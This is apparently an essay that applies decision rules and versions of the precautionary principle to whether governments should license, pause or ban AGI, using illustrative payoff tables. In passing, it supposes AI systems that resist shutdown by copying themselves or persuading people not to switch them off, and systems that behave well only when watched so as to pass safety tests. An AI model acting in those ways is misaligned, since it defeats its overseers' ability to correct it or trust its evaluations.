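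The assumption that the first two states are equally likely hardly affects the choice between delay and a ban, because the threshold stays between 62.5 and 66.7 per cent whatever their relative probability. The assumption matters more to the choice between building now and delay. Building now is better only if the probability that control needs more work, given that control is possible, is below one in nine.

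Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that gamma-maximin gives the same answer as maximising expected value when the set contains only one probability. When the set contains every possible probability, the least favourable one makes the worst outcome certain, so the rule becomes maximin. A regulator who adopts gamma-maximin therefore has to decide which probabilities are reasonable, which largely repeats the dispute about evidence. But this dispute can be easier to settle, because people who cannot agree whether *p* is 2 or 20 per cent may still agree that it is below 65.

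MIRI claims that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. That claim alone does not justify a permanent ban, because control might still become possible after another thirty years of work, in which case delay would be a much better choice. An argument for never building requires a high probability for the last column specifically.

### Farber's α-precautionary principle

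In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Farber (2012) turns the Hurwicz rule into a procedure for regulators who face a possible catastrophe and cannot quantify its likelihood. Under what Farber calls the α-precautionary principle, officials identify the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, then decide how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing the two. They express that decision as α, the weight on the worst case. Setting α to 1 gives maximin.

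Farber prefers this to a technical risk assessment mainly because politicians and the public can understand the questions, so that elected officials make the value judgement openly instead of leaving it to experts' models. An oversight body, such as the US Office of Management and Budget, could publish benchmark values of α and ask an agency to explain any important departure from them.

Farber uses climate change as an example of a case for strong precaution. The cost of doing nothing is α times the harm in the worst case plus 1 − α times the harm in the best case. Suppose the worst case is the end of civilisation, valued at a loss of $1,000 trillion, and the best case is that warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion. Even an optimist who sets α at 0.01 would then put the cost of doing nothing at 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion, which would justify a large investment in prevention.

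Farber comes to a milder conclusion about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles and devices. Nanotechnology might bring new cancer treatments and cheap clean water, but some nanomaterials damage the lungs of mice. Because the possible benefits are so large, the principle would probably not justify blocking research, but it would justify safety studies and restrictions on uses that might expose the public to nanomaterials.

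AGI has a worst case like that of the climate example and large potential benefits like those of nanotechnology. The choice of α therefore matters much more than it does for climate change, where Farber shows that almost any value leads to the same policy. For AGI, α can determine the policy, as the example of the two officials with values of 0.69 and 0.71 showed. Farber offers only general suggestions for choosing it, such as studying how people handle ambiguity or letting norms develop with experience.

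Farber's version improves on the plain Hurwicz rule in one respect, because it applies the weights to the expected results of rival models rather than to single outcomes. Suppose one model of AGI puts the chance that it is never controllable at 10 per cent and another puts it at 80, with the remainder split equally between the other two states. Delay is worth 76.5 under the first model and 17 under the second. It then beats both alternatives until α reaches about 0.78, whereas under the plain rule it could never win. The difference arises because each model's average includes the middle column, which the plain rule ignores.

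### When the list of states is incomplete

All these rules assume that the table lists every state that matters. When regulators approved CFCs, such a table would have left out the ozone hole. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, use this kind of ignorance to argue for precaution. People cannot list the possibilities they have not thought of, but they can learn from experience that such possibilities exist and tend to be unpleasant. If most surprises are bad, an analysis limited to known hazards will make poorly understood projects look better than they are, and a precautionary rule can correct the bias.

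Grant and Quiggin offer two versions of the rule. Both require a secure option, one not open to surprises, because without one the rule might forbid everything. The Strong Form excludes any plan open to unfavourable surprises. The Modified Form allows such a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss.

A made-up project shows the difference. The project is worth 8 based on its known hazards, but there is a one-in-five chance of a hazard nobody has thought of, which would make the project worth −40. A study costing 1 would reveal this hazard if it exists.

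- A regulator who considers only the known hazards sees no reason to pay for the study and approves the project. The true average result is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 40, or −1.6.
- Under the Strong Form the regulator rejects the project and gets 0. The regulator does not even commission the study, since paying for it and then having to cancel would leave a loss of 1.
- Under the Modified Form the regulator commissions the study and approves the project only if it finds nothing. The average result is 0.8 × 8 − 1, or 5.4.

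Grant and Quiggin think it perverse to rule out a study in the name of caution. They show that the Modified Form does better than the Strong Form whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not and the loss from the fallback is smaller than the gain the project seemed likely to bring. They also read the precautionary principle as a rule about who must supply the evidence when a developer needs a regulator's approval for a project.

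Their argument gives some support to delaying AGI and studying it, but it supports a permanent ban only if a ban is a secure option. A ban is secure in the table because it is assigned 30 points in every column. A real ban could also have bad consequences that nobody foresaw, as Manson's argument about precautions implies. The fallback is also in doubt, because researchers who study small systems can stop if they find something alarming, but people who discover the problem by building a superintelligence may not be able to switch it off.

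Unlisted states also matter less under some rules than one might expect. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add a "residual state" for everything missing from the list and set limits on how badly each option could turn out in it. Under minimax regret, the safe option wins if the risky option's largest regret in the residual state exceeds the safe option's largest regret in the listed states, with each state weighted by how fully it belongs on the list. In the AGI table, never building has a largest regret of 70. Even if the residual state had full weight, delay would lose to never building only if it scored below −40 there, which is much worse than extinction's score of 0. The effect of unlisted states is easier to see under gamma-maximin, where people who think there are many undiscovered ways to lose control of AGI should raise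 their highest reasonable value of *p*.

### Which rules lead to a ban

With the payoffs in the table, maximin always leads to a ban. The Hurwicz rule and gamma-maximin lead to one only if the regulator is pessimistic enough, and the other rules favour building, either now or later. But these results depend heavily on the 30 points assigned to never building.

For rules that use probabilities, a payoff of 30 for never building AGI means that a future without it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble, so they should give never building AGI a higher payoff. Raising the payoff to 60 changes several of the answers.

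| Rule | If never building scores 30 | If never building scores 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never build | Never build |
| Maximax | Build now | Build now |
| Hurwicz | Build now if α is below 0.7, never build if above | Build now if α is below 0.4, never build if above |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Never build |
| Equal probabilities | Delay | Never build, by a small margin |
| Gamma-maximin | Delay if the highest reasonable *p* is below about 65%, never build if above | Delay if it is below about 29%, never build if above |

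Under minimax regret, the choice switches from delay to a ban when never building AGI scores more than 50, halfway between extinction and the best future. Two people who accept the same rule and the same evidence about AGI could therefore still disagree about a ban because they rate life without AGI differently.

"Consider the worst case" could refer to several rules, so it cannot justify a ban without further argument. Even under maximin, the case for a ban depends on the last column. If AGI is certain to be controllable eventually, the lowest payoff for delay is 80 and maximin selects delay. Someone who uses maximin to argue for a permanent ban has to show that AGI might really never be controllable, and the bare possibility is no stronger evidence here than it was for the catastrophe principle.

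## When it is reasonable to guard against the worst case

Maximin ignores the size of the gains that people give up for safety, so following it everywhere would be foolish. Even its best-known defender, the philosopher John Rawls, wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide" to choice under uncertainty. He also described the special situations in which he thought it was suitable, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner later rebuilt the precautionary principle on that description. If AGI fits that description, there is a case for precaution that does not depend on knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

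### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Rawls was writing about justice. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor in it, or what religion they would follow. He argued that they would choose as cautiously as if an enemy were going to assign them their places. Three features of the situation, which he took from the economist William Fellner, make this much caution sensible:

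- The people choosing cannot know the probabilities, or have only extremely insecure estimates of them.
- They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they reject could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.

Rawls discussed a sequence of choices that shows what happens without these features. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, because its worst outcome, 1/*n*, is better than 0. That is reasonable when *n* is 2, but when *n* is a million it means giving up a chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls replied that such extremes cannot arise in the design of a just society, because his other principles exclude them. Nobody can give that reply about AGI, since its supporters expect enormous gains.

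In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner illustrated the conditions with a choice between two options. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B is clearly the sensible choice, because an extra $50 is not worth risking your life for. If you knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million and that B would almost certainly bring the slap, you might prefer A.

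Under Gardiner's principle, people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold. He added that the threat must be realistic, which excludes the far-fetched disasters that made the catastrophe principle absurd. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops met all these requirements.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. Homeowners who know how often houses burn down still buy fire insurance, because the premium is a small loss and an uninsured fire could ruin them. This suggests that the conditions do not all matter equally. Rawls later held that maximin can be sensible when the probabilities are only partly unreliable, provided the guaranteed minimum is satisfactory and the alternatives could be intolerable.

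*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases, and argues that a handful of different practices from navigational systems match them better. That would be a good reason not to treat his principle as the whole of precaution, but it doesn't settle whether the principle gives good advice where its conditions hold.

### Harsanyi's job in Chicago

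The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard counterexample to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so maximin forbids taking the Chicago job, however good it is and however unlikely a crash is. The same reasoning would rule out crossing the street or getting married.

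This refutes maximin as a general rule, as Rawls accepted, but not Gardiner's principle, because the choice of jobs does not meet two of its conditions. Anyone can look up how often planes crash, and the person cares a great deal about having the better job.

Harsanyi also granted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but only where maximising expected value would lead to the same choice or one nearly as good. Gardiner's example supports him. Suppose that $50 is worth 1 point to you, $100 is worth 2, the slap is worth 0 and the bullet is worth minus 100,000. Then A has the higher expected value only if the chance of the bullet is below about 1 in 50,000, whatever the odds under B.

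But this also supports Gardiner's argument. You could be confident that the chance is above 1 in 50,000 without having any idea whether it is 1 per cent or 60 per cent. His conditions pick out cases where nearly every probability a reasonable person might hold leads to the same choice, so not knowing the right one does little harm. Whether AGI is such a case depends on how much people would lose by avoiding it.

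### Whether the probabilities are really missing

Other economists objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, rejects this objection because it assumes that people know the odds and disregard them, like someone who turns down a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001 per cent chance of disaster. Under Knightian uncertainty, people don't know the odds. Sunstein concedes that the objection has some force when people know the range in which a probability falls. If regulators knew only that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, maximin could still require them to eliminate it at great cost.

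Sunstein's reply does not fully answer the objection. Even when the odds are unknown, someone who follows maximin must give up any benefit, however large, for the slightest improvement in the worst outcome. Gardiner's principle avoids this only because it is limited to cases where people care little about the benefit. Anyone who drops that condition still has to answer the objection.

A more radical objection is that probabilities are never missing. Milton Friedman, following Leonard Savage, held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Phillips-Robins's argument about subway passengers is similar. Sunstein agrees that we can infer probabilities from people's choices, but points out that we can do the same with his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strangers. These probabilities describe how the dogs behave, but the dogs may still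 have no idea how dangerous cars are. Sunstein thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often at least place a risk between, say, 1 and 5 per cent. Sunstein accepts this, but says that these exotic cases do occur and that we are living with some of them. AGI is at least close to being one, since the estimates described earlier range from a fraction of 1 per cent to well over 10 per cent, and nobody has shown which to trust.

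*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity-aversion. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Risk-avoidance is the view that worse scenarios deserve extra attention even when the odds are known, so this defence would still work if someone discovered the probabilities. Risk-avoidance doesn't require considering only the worst case. For example, someone might multiply a possible gain by the square of its probability instead of by the probability itself. A 90 per cent chance of 100 points, with a 10 per cent chance of nothing, would then be worth 81 points, compared with an expected value of 90 and a value of 0 under maximin.

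### Sunstein's test

Another objection to Gardiner's principle is that it is trivial. If people lose almost nothing by avoiding a possible catastrophe, they should obviously avoid it. Sunstein considers this the weakest objection but agrees that real disputes are rarely so easy. Following maximin on climate change would mean much higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty, so he finds it implausible that governments could care "very little" about the cost. Gardiner had argued that the cost was manageable, especially compared with the possible damage from warming. But that changes the condition, since people can care a great deal about a cost and still think it much smaller than the damage.

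Sunstein makes this change openly. He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it.

In one of Sunstein's examples, the first option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while the second has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Following maximin means choosing the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. Similarly, suppose a new technology might bring a net gain of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it, but regulators might reasonably allow it if they could easily bear the loss. Sunstein's two questions can be answered without probabilities, but they require a rough idea of how much better or worse the outcomes are, whereas maximin requires only their order.

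Guarding against the worst case can also leave people exposed to other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend so much on eliminating the first possible catastrophe that it had nothing left for the likely hazards.

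In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators might well do best to follow maximin when they face catastrophic risks to which they cannot assign probabilities. He is more guarded in the 2024 paper, where he warns of serious problems if eliminating the worst case would impose high costs and risks, eliminate large benefits or potential "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. A ban on AGI might do all three. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against possible catastrophes of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he gives AI as an example.

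### AGI against the conditions

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to trigger the precautionary principle. It compares their warnings against waiting for conclusive proof with the case small island states made in the 1990s climate negotiations, when the scientific consensus on climate change was weaker than it is now. Alarm alone would be poor evidence, because experts can share a mistake. Sunstein notes that Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops now looks badly out of date. But the precedents Tokson collected give some independent reason to take the threat from AGI seriously, so it meets Gardiner's requirement, which is only that the threat be credible.

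AGI also largely meets the condition that probabilities are missing. Regulators can do without probabilities when even the smallest possible benefit exceeds the cost. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth adopting. This method does not work for AGI, because both the possible harm and the possible benefit range from almost nothing to enormous.

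Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have acknowledged it as a risk of AI. They were among the signatories of a 2023 statement, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes, that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. However, maximin supports a ban only if the ban's own worst outcome is acceptable. An unenforceable ban cannot guarantee that, because even if most countries obeyed it, one could secretly build AGI with little testing, and extinction would still be possible.

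The condition about caring little for further gains is the hardest to meet. Let *V* be the score of never building AGI, on the earlier scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best future. Caring little for further gains means putting *V* very close to 100. A ban that everyone obeyed would have a higher expected value than building AGI if the chance of extinction from building it exceeded (100 − *V*)/100, which is 40 per cent if *V* is 60 and 5 per cent if *V* is 95.

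Many people could not honestly do that, because they hope AGI will cure most diseases and end poverty. Three arguments might make the condition easier to meet.

One condition, as Rawls later explained it, is that the guaranteed minimum is already satisfactory, so further gains matter little. A healthy person in a rich country might well find life without AGI satisfactory, but someone with a fatal illness that AGI might cure has good reason to disagree.

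Another argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Many people think of extinction this way. But if banning AGI also carried a realistic chance of extinction, for instance by leaving people without a defence against an engineered pandemic, both options would risk the same unacceptable outcome and Aldred's argument would favour neither.

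The third argument appeals to justice between generations. Writing about climate change, McKinnon compares the worst result of unneeded precautions, which she calls "Unnecessary Expenditure", with a "Methane Nightmare" in which survival on Earth becomes very difficult. She argues that we should not impose on later generations conditions that we could not accept ourselves. This argument applies well to a permanent loss of control, which later generations would have to live with, but less well to extinction, which would leave no later generations to suffer them. An unneeded ban on AGI could also do much more harm than wasting money.

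### Whether people need AGI for the gains

The best reply to the problem of large gains is that people could get most of them without AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes this argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prohibit systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and to keep building what he calls "Tool AI". An auction-bidding program, for example, is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, is extremely capable but can only play Go. Aguirre would allow systems with two of the three properties, but only with much more careful management.

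In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre claims that by stopping short of superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". People have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and many of the most capable ones are specialised. Physics and medicine already have experts, who could achieve far more with better tools. Aguirre concedes that curing every disease would take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if AGI does offer something that tools cannot, people can wait until it is safe and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas a disaster caused by rushing might be final.

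Aguirre says Tool AI must also be controllable. People must make the important decisions, and where a system acts on its own, its makers must quantify the chance of failure and justify the figure. He hopes engineers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a human can always shut it down. He restated the case for purpose-built tools on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in May 2026, adding liability and limits on access.

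Medicine gives Aguirre's claim some support. Without AGI, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has tested it on patients in a Phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug works. Much of the time needed to develop a drug goes into treating patients and observing the results, and a more intelligent system could shorten that time only to a limited extent. AGI might still find many more drugs worth testing.

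Aguirre's position is harder to defend for work that needs both breadth and independence. A system that could plan a research programme, run it for weeks and change course without asking anyone might discover things that specialised tools would miss. But it would be much closer than AlphaGo to the combination Aguirre wants to prohibit, and it would work more slowly if people had to approve each important decision.

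It is also unclear whether people could control such systems. Aguirre thought Tool AI was probably manageable, at least while it was about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025. If more powerful systems bring large gains, that will be good evidence that the gains do not require superintelligence, but poor evidence that AI meeting Aguirre's standard of control can provide them.

His hope for mathematical guarantees has some basis, because computers can already check long proofs, such as the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. But mathematicians started with an exact statement of that problem, while engineers would first have to define exactly what it means for a human to be able to shut down a system that might copy itself or talk someone out of pressing the off switch.

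Aguirre's argument is a good reason to score *V* higher, although nobody can say by how much. It is most convincing about the next decade or two, when people will still be finding uses for the AI they already have. It is much less convincing about a future in which nobody ever builds AGI, because even a small yearly difference between what tools and AGI could achieve would add up over centuries.

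### Which policies pass

The result therefore depends on the policy. The table compares three policies, with losses and effects invented for illustration on the same scale of 0 to 100. The last column is roughly the points lost divided by the product of 100 and the share of the risk removed.

| Policy | Points lost if AGI would have been safe anyway | Share of extinction risk removed | Worth adopting if the chance of extinction exceeds |
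|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with safety tests | 0.1 | A quarter | About 0.4% |
| Pause until control is reliable | 1 | Half | About 2% |
| Permanent ban, if tools supply most of the gains | 5 | All | 5% |
| Permanent ban, if they do not | 40 | All | 40% |

With the numbers in the table, most of the AI experts in the forecasting tournament described earlier should support both the licence and the pause, since their median estimate was 3 per cent. Fewer than half should support a permanent ban, even if tools supply most of the gains. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, so they would divide roughly evenly over the licence, and most would reject the pause. These estimates are too unreliable to settle the matter, but they show that a licence is reasonable over a much wider range of opinion than a ban.

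A permanent ban fails the condition about gains unless tools can supply nearly everything that AGI could. Aguirre's asymmetry doesn't support a permanent ban either, because people who wait can collect the gains later only if the restriction can end. A pause on the most capable systems comes much closer to meeting the condition, since people keep their existing tools and give up only some years of AGI's additional benefits. How much those years matter depends on what people alive now would lose from the delay.

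Aguirre's own policy in *How to not build AGI* (2025) is to prohibit runaway development towards superintelligence and have strong institutions manage powerful general systems. One of his methods is to build controls into AI chips so that a chip stops after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renews its permission. These controls could enforce a licence or a pause, and governments could lift them if evidence of safety emerged.

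Neither a licence nor a pause strictly satisfies maximin, because a regulator might license a dangerous system by mistake or end a pause too early, so extinction remains possible. Maximin supports a pause more naturally if governments treat it as a decision about the next few years. People would then give up only a few years of benefits, and the worst outcome in that period would be tolerable if every country capable of building AGI complied. At the end of the pause, governments would have to ask Sunstein's two questions again. If control never became reliable and they kept renewing the pause, it would amount to a permanent ban, and the lost benefits would grow with each renewal.

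## Whether the principle contradicts itself

The argument for a pause or a ban assumes that holding back is safer. Critics reply that holding back has dangers of its own, so a strong precautionary principle cannot consistently recommend it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that because there are risks on all sides, the principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between" (quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*). The philosopher Martin Peterson has a different objection, that the principle conflicts with basic rules of rational choice whatever the dangers are.

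### Dangers on every side

*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates Sunstein's charge with climate change. Many people will probably die if governments fail to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but the social and economic changes needed to cut them may leave many people worse off. If a principle forbids anything that threatens serious harm, however unlikely the harm or burdensome the precaution, it requires governments both to cut emissions and not to cut them.

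Only strong versions of the principle contradict themselves. A weak version says only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, so it cannot forbid every option. Sunstein himself wrote in *The Paralyzing Principle* (*Regulation*, 2002) that "no reasonable person could object" to the weakest versions.

Maximin has the same problem, which we can see by adding a fourth column to the earlier table about AGI. The column represents a state in which AGI is controllable by default, but some decades from now an engineered pandemic kills everyone unless AGI has designed a defence.

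| | Controllable by default | Controllable after more work | Never controllable | Disaster that only AGI could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Delay, then build | 90 | 80 | 0 | 90 |
| Never build | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Never building used to guarantee 30 points. Now every option has a worst payoff of 0, and maximin cannot choose between them.

One could break the tie in favour of delay by comparing the second-worst payoffs, which are 0 for building now, 80 for delay and 30 for never building. But as with the rule that treats all states as equally likely, the answer depends on how the states are divided. If someone splits "never controllable" into two columns, delay has two zeros and never building wins.

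The other rules still select an option. Under minimax regret, the largest regrets are 80 for building now, 30 for delay and 100 for never building, so the rule still selects delay. The fourth column also reverses one earlier result. When a future without AGI scored 60 instead of 30 in the first three columns, minimax regret favoured a ban. It now favours delay, because the largest regret for a ban is now 100.

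The results under Gamma-maximin hardly change. If people think the chance of the fourth state is at most 10 per cent, never building is worth 27 points at worst instead of 30. Delay beats never building as long as the highest reasonable probability that AGI is never controllable is below about 68 per cent, compared with 65 before. So Sunstein's charge is serious for rules that consider only how bad the worst outcome is, but much less so for rules that also consider how likely it is.

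### Races and enforcement

Two other dangers of holding back bear more directly on AGI policy than a future pandemic does. A careless rival might build AGI first, or governments might be able to prevent that only by fighting a nuclear war or creating a permanent police state. Such a state would itself be an existential catastrophe.

If either of these replaces the pandemic column, the payoffs are 100 for building now and 0 for both delay and never building, assuming that a delay needs the same enforcement as a ban. Maximin again produces a tie. Minimax regret selects building now, because its largest regret is 80, compared with 100 for the other two options. With this column, a cautious rule supports racing, so its recommendation depends on whether the column belongs in the table.

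*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why a race could continue even if everyone in it feared the result. Take two rivals, and suppose that whoever deploys AGI first wins a prize worth 50, unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20 per cent chance and costs both of them *D*. (These numbers are invented.) If a government expects its rival to deploy anyway, its choices are worth:

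- Deploy first: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × *D*, or 40 − 0.2*D*.
- Wait: −0.2*D*.

Deploying is better by 40 whatever *D* is, because the government suffers the catastrophe either way. If *D* is 1,000, deploying has an expected value of −160 and waiting has an expected value of −200, so the government deploys. The paper calls the range of cases in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

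The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever the government does. If waiting would lead the rival to wait too, the government is comparing −160 with 0. The paper cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The paper also proposes changing the payoffs once the race is under way, by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage or by sharing the prize.

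So it matters who is applying the precautionary principle. A single government in a race to build AGI may find that every option open to it could end in extinction. If all the governments capable of building AGI chose together, they could agree to stop, which none of them can do alone. They would still have to enforce the agreement. If enforcement is too weak, a rival may cheat, and if it is too harsh, it may start a war.

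### Which of these threats are plausible

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic removes some of these columns. An engineered pandemic is a realistic danger, but the fourth state also requires that vaccines, early detection and specialised AI all fail where AGI would succeed. There is little reason to expect that in the next ten years. The possibility is harder to dismiss over several centuries, so it is a problem for a permanent ban but hardly for a short pause.

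A rival developer is realistic, since several companies and more than one country are working on advanced AI. Enforcement could start a war, depending on the method. Threatening to bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed state plainly could. Aguirre's chips, which stop working unless a regulator renews their permission, would be much less likely to do so.

A plausibility test therefore helps, but it is not enough. Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the contradiction returns whenever the harm a precaution might cause is as well supported as the harm it is meant to prevent.

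Steel also rejects two other replies. In one, Per Sandin suggests that people apply the principle in a context where one danger is salient. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and the evolution of resistant bacteria is outside that context. Steel objects that focusing on one danger is not a good reason to ignore another plausible and significant harm. Similarly, an official who treats a ban on AGI as a precaution against AGI alone is ignoring the harm the ban might cause.

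The other reply appeals to the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If so, avoiding harm from a new technology might take priority over securing its benefits. But regulating is also an action. As Steel points out, this view would make a government more responsible for the harm its regulations cause than for the harm it fails to prevent, which counts against regulating.

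### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel answers that precautions must be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

Steel uses "version" to mean a particular choice of harm condition, evidence condition and remedy. One version he favours is that people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe. Climate change meets these conditions. A carbon tax does not, because its estimated cost is between 1 and 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050, which Steel does not consider a catastrophe. The principle therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it. By contrast, Steel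 uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate that the principle cannot justify a pre-emptive war if no version can consistently recommend it.

Suppose the catastrophe in Steel's version is an existential one. Building AGI meets the conditions, and the proposed precautions can then go through the same test:

- Racing to build AGI as a protection against pandemics fails, because building AGI is what triggered the principle in the first place.
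- A worldwide ban backed by threats of military strikes on nuclear powers fails, because there is a plausible mechanism by which it leads to nuclear war.
- A permanent ban in one country fails if it makes a careless rival more likely to build AGI first.
- An agreed pause, which governments can verify and which leaves people their existing tools, passes unless there is good reason to expect a disaster during the pause that only AGI could prevent.
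- A licence with safety tests passes most easily, although a very slow one could also help a rival.

Steel's requirements therefore do restore a verdict for AGI, provided the major powers can reach some agreement. They rule out reckless building and reckless enforcement, which leaves licences and agreed pauses. Efficiency favours licensing because it is cheaper, but only if it deals with the threat. If the tests cannot detect a system that behaves well only when watched, licensed development could still plausibly lead to extinction, and the same version of the principle would require a pause.

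The verdict also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Neil Manson, whose three-part analysis Steel builds on, complains in a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Steel leaves this unclear. Most people would agree that climate change could be a catastrophe and that a small loss of output would not be, but Manson asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. For AGI, if the harm condition were lowered from extinction to tens of millions of deaths, a long pause could fail the consistency test by delaying enough cures.

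Every option could fail for a government in a race with no prospect of an agreement. Steel thinks people should then look for another version of the principle, because his most basic requirement is that scientific uncertainty must not paralyse them. They could demand stronger evidence until only one of the threats still qualifies. But this amounts to asking which threat is better supported, and it suggests the simpler rule of choosing the option least likely to lead to a catastrophe. Under this rule, a ban would be better than delay in the four-column table whenever the disaster that only AGI could prevent is less likely than AGI that nobody can ever control. Peterson's argument is about rules of this kind.

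### Peterson's first theorem

*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) sets out conditions that any reasonable decision rule should satisfy, and proves that the precautionary principle cannot satisfy them all. Under the paper's first version of the principle, people should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and be indifferent if both are equally likely to have one. "Fatal" here means catastrophic, and the theorem doesn't depend on exactly which outcomes count as catastrophic.

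The condition that causes the trouble is covariance, the idea that it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely, other things being equal. More exactly, suppose an act has two possible outcomes, and the worse one is more likely. If the outcomes are swapped, so that each happens in all the circumstances where the other would have happened, covariance implies that the changed act is better.

Consider two ways of developing AGI, with invented probabilities.

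| | Extinction | Great result | Modest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Second plan | 1% | 9% | 90% |

These plans are equally good under Peterson's version of the principle because they carry the same chance of extinction. But the first plan is better under covariance because it is the second plan with the great and modest results swapped, so nobody can consistently accept both the principle and covariance.

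The same clash can occur between two catastrophes. Suppose both extinction and the death of half of humanity count as fatal. One plan has a 0.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of the lesser catastrophe, while another has a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.9 per cent chance of the lesser catastrophe. The total is 1 per cent for both, so the principle ranks them equally, even though the first plan is nine times as likely to cause extinction.

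Advocates of precaution could easily avoid the contradiction by dropping the part about indifference. They could say that people should first minimise the chance of catastrophe, then use the other outcomes to break ties. Stewart, who later strengthened the theorem, acknowledges that they might not accept the indifference part. But under that rule, if one plan's chance of extinction were one in a billion higher than another's, no benefit, not even the end of all disease, could make up for it.

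### The second theorem and trade-offs

Peterson's second theorem concerns a milder version of the principle that avoids this extreme. It says to prefer the act less likely to be fatal only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough to matter. The theorem says that this version is inconsistent with three other conditions taken together:

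- Dominance. If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
- Total order. People can compare any two acts, and their preferences are transitive, so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- The Archimedean condition. A small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe can be outweighed by better chances of good outcomes.

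In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble that has a 25 per cent chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average outcome by 0.5, and then moving ten points from −10 to −5 returns it to its original value.

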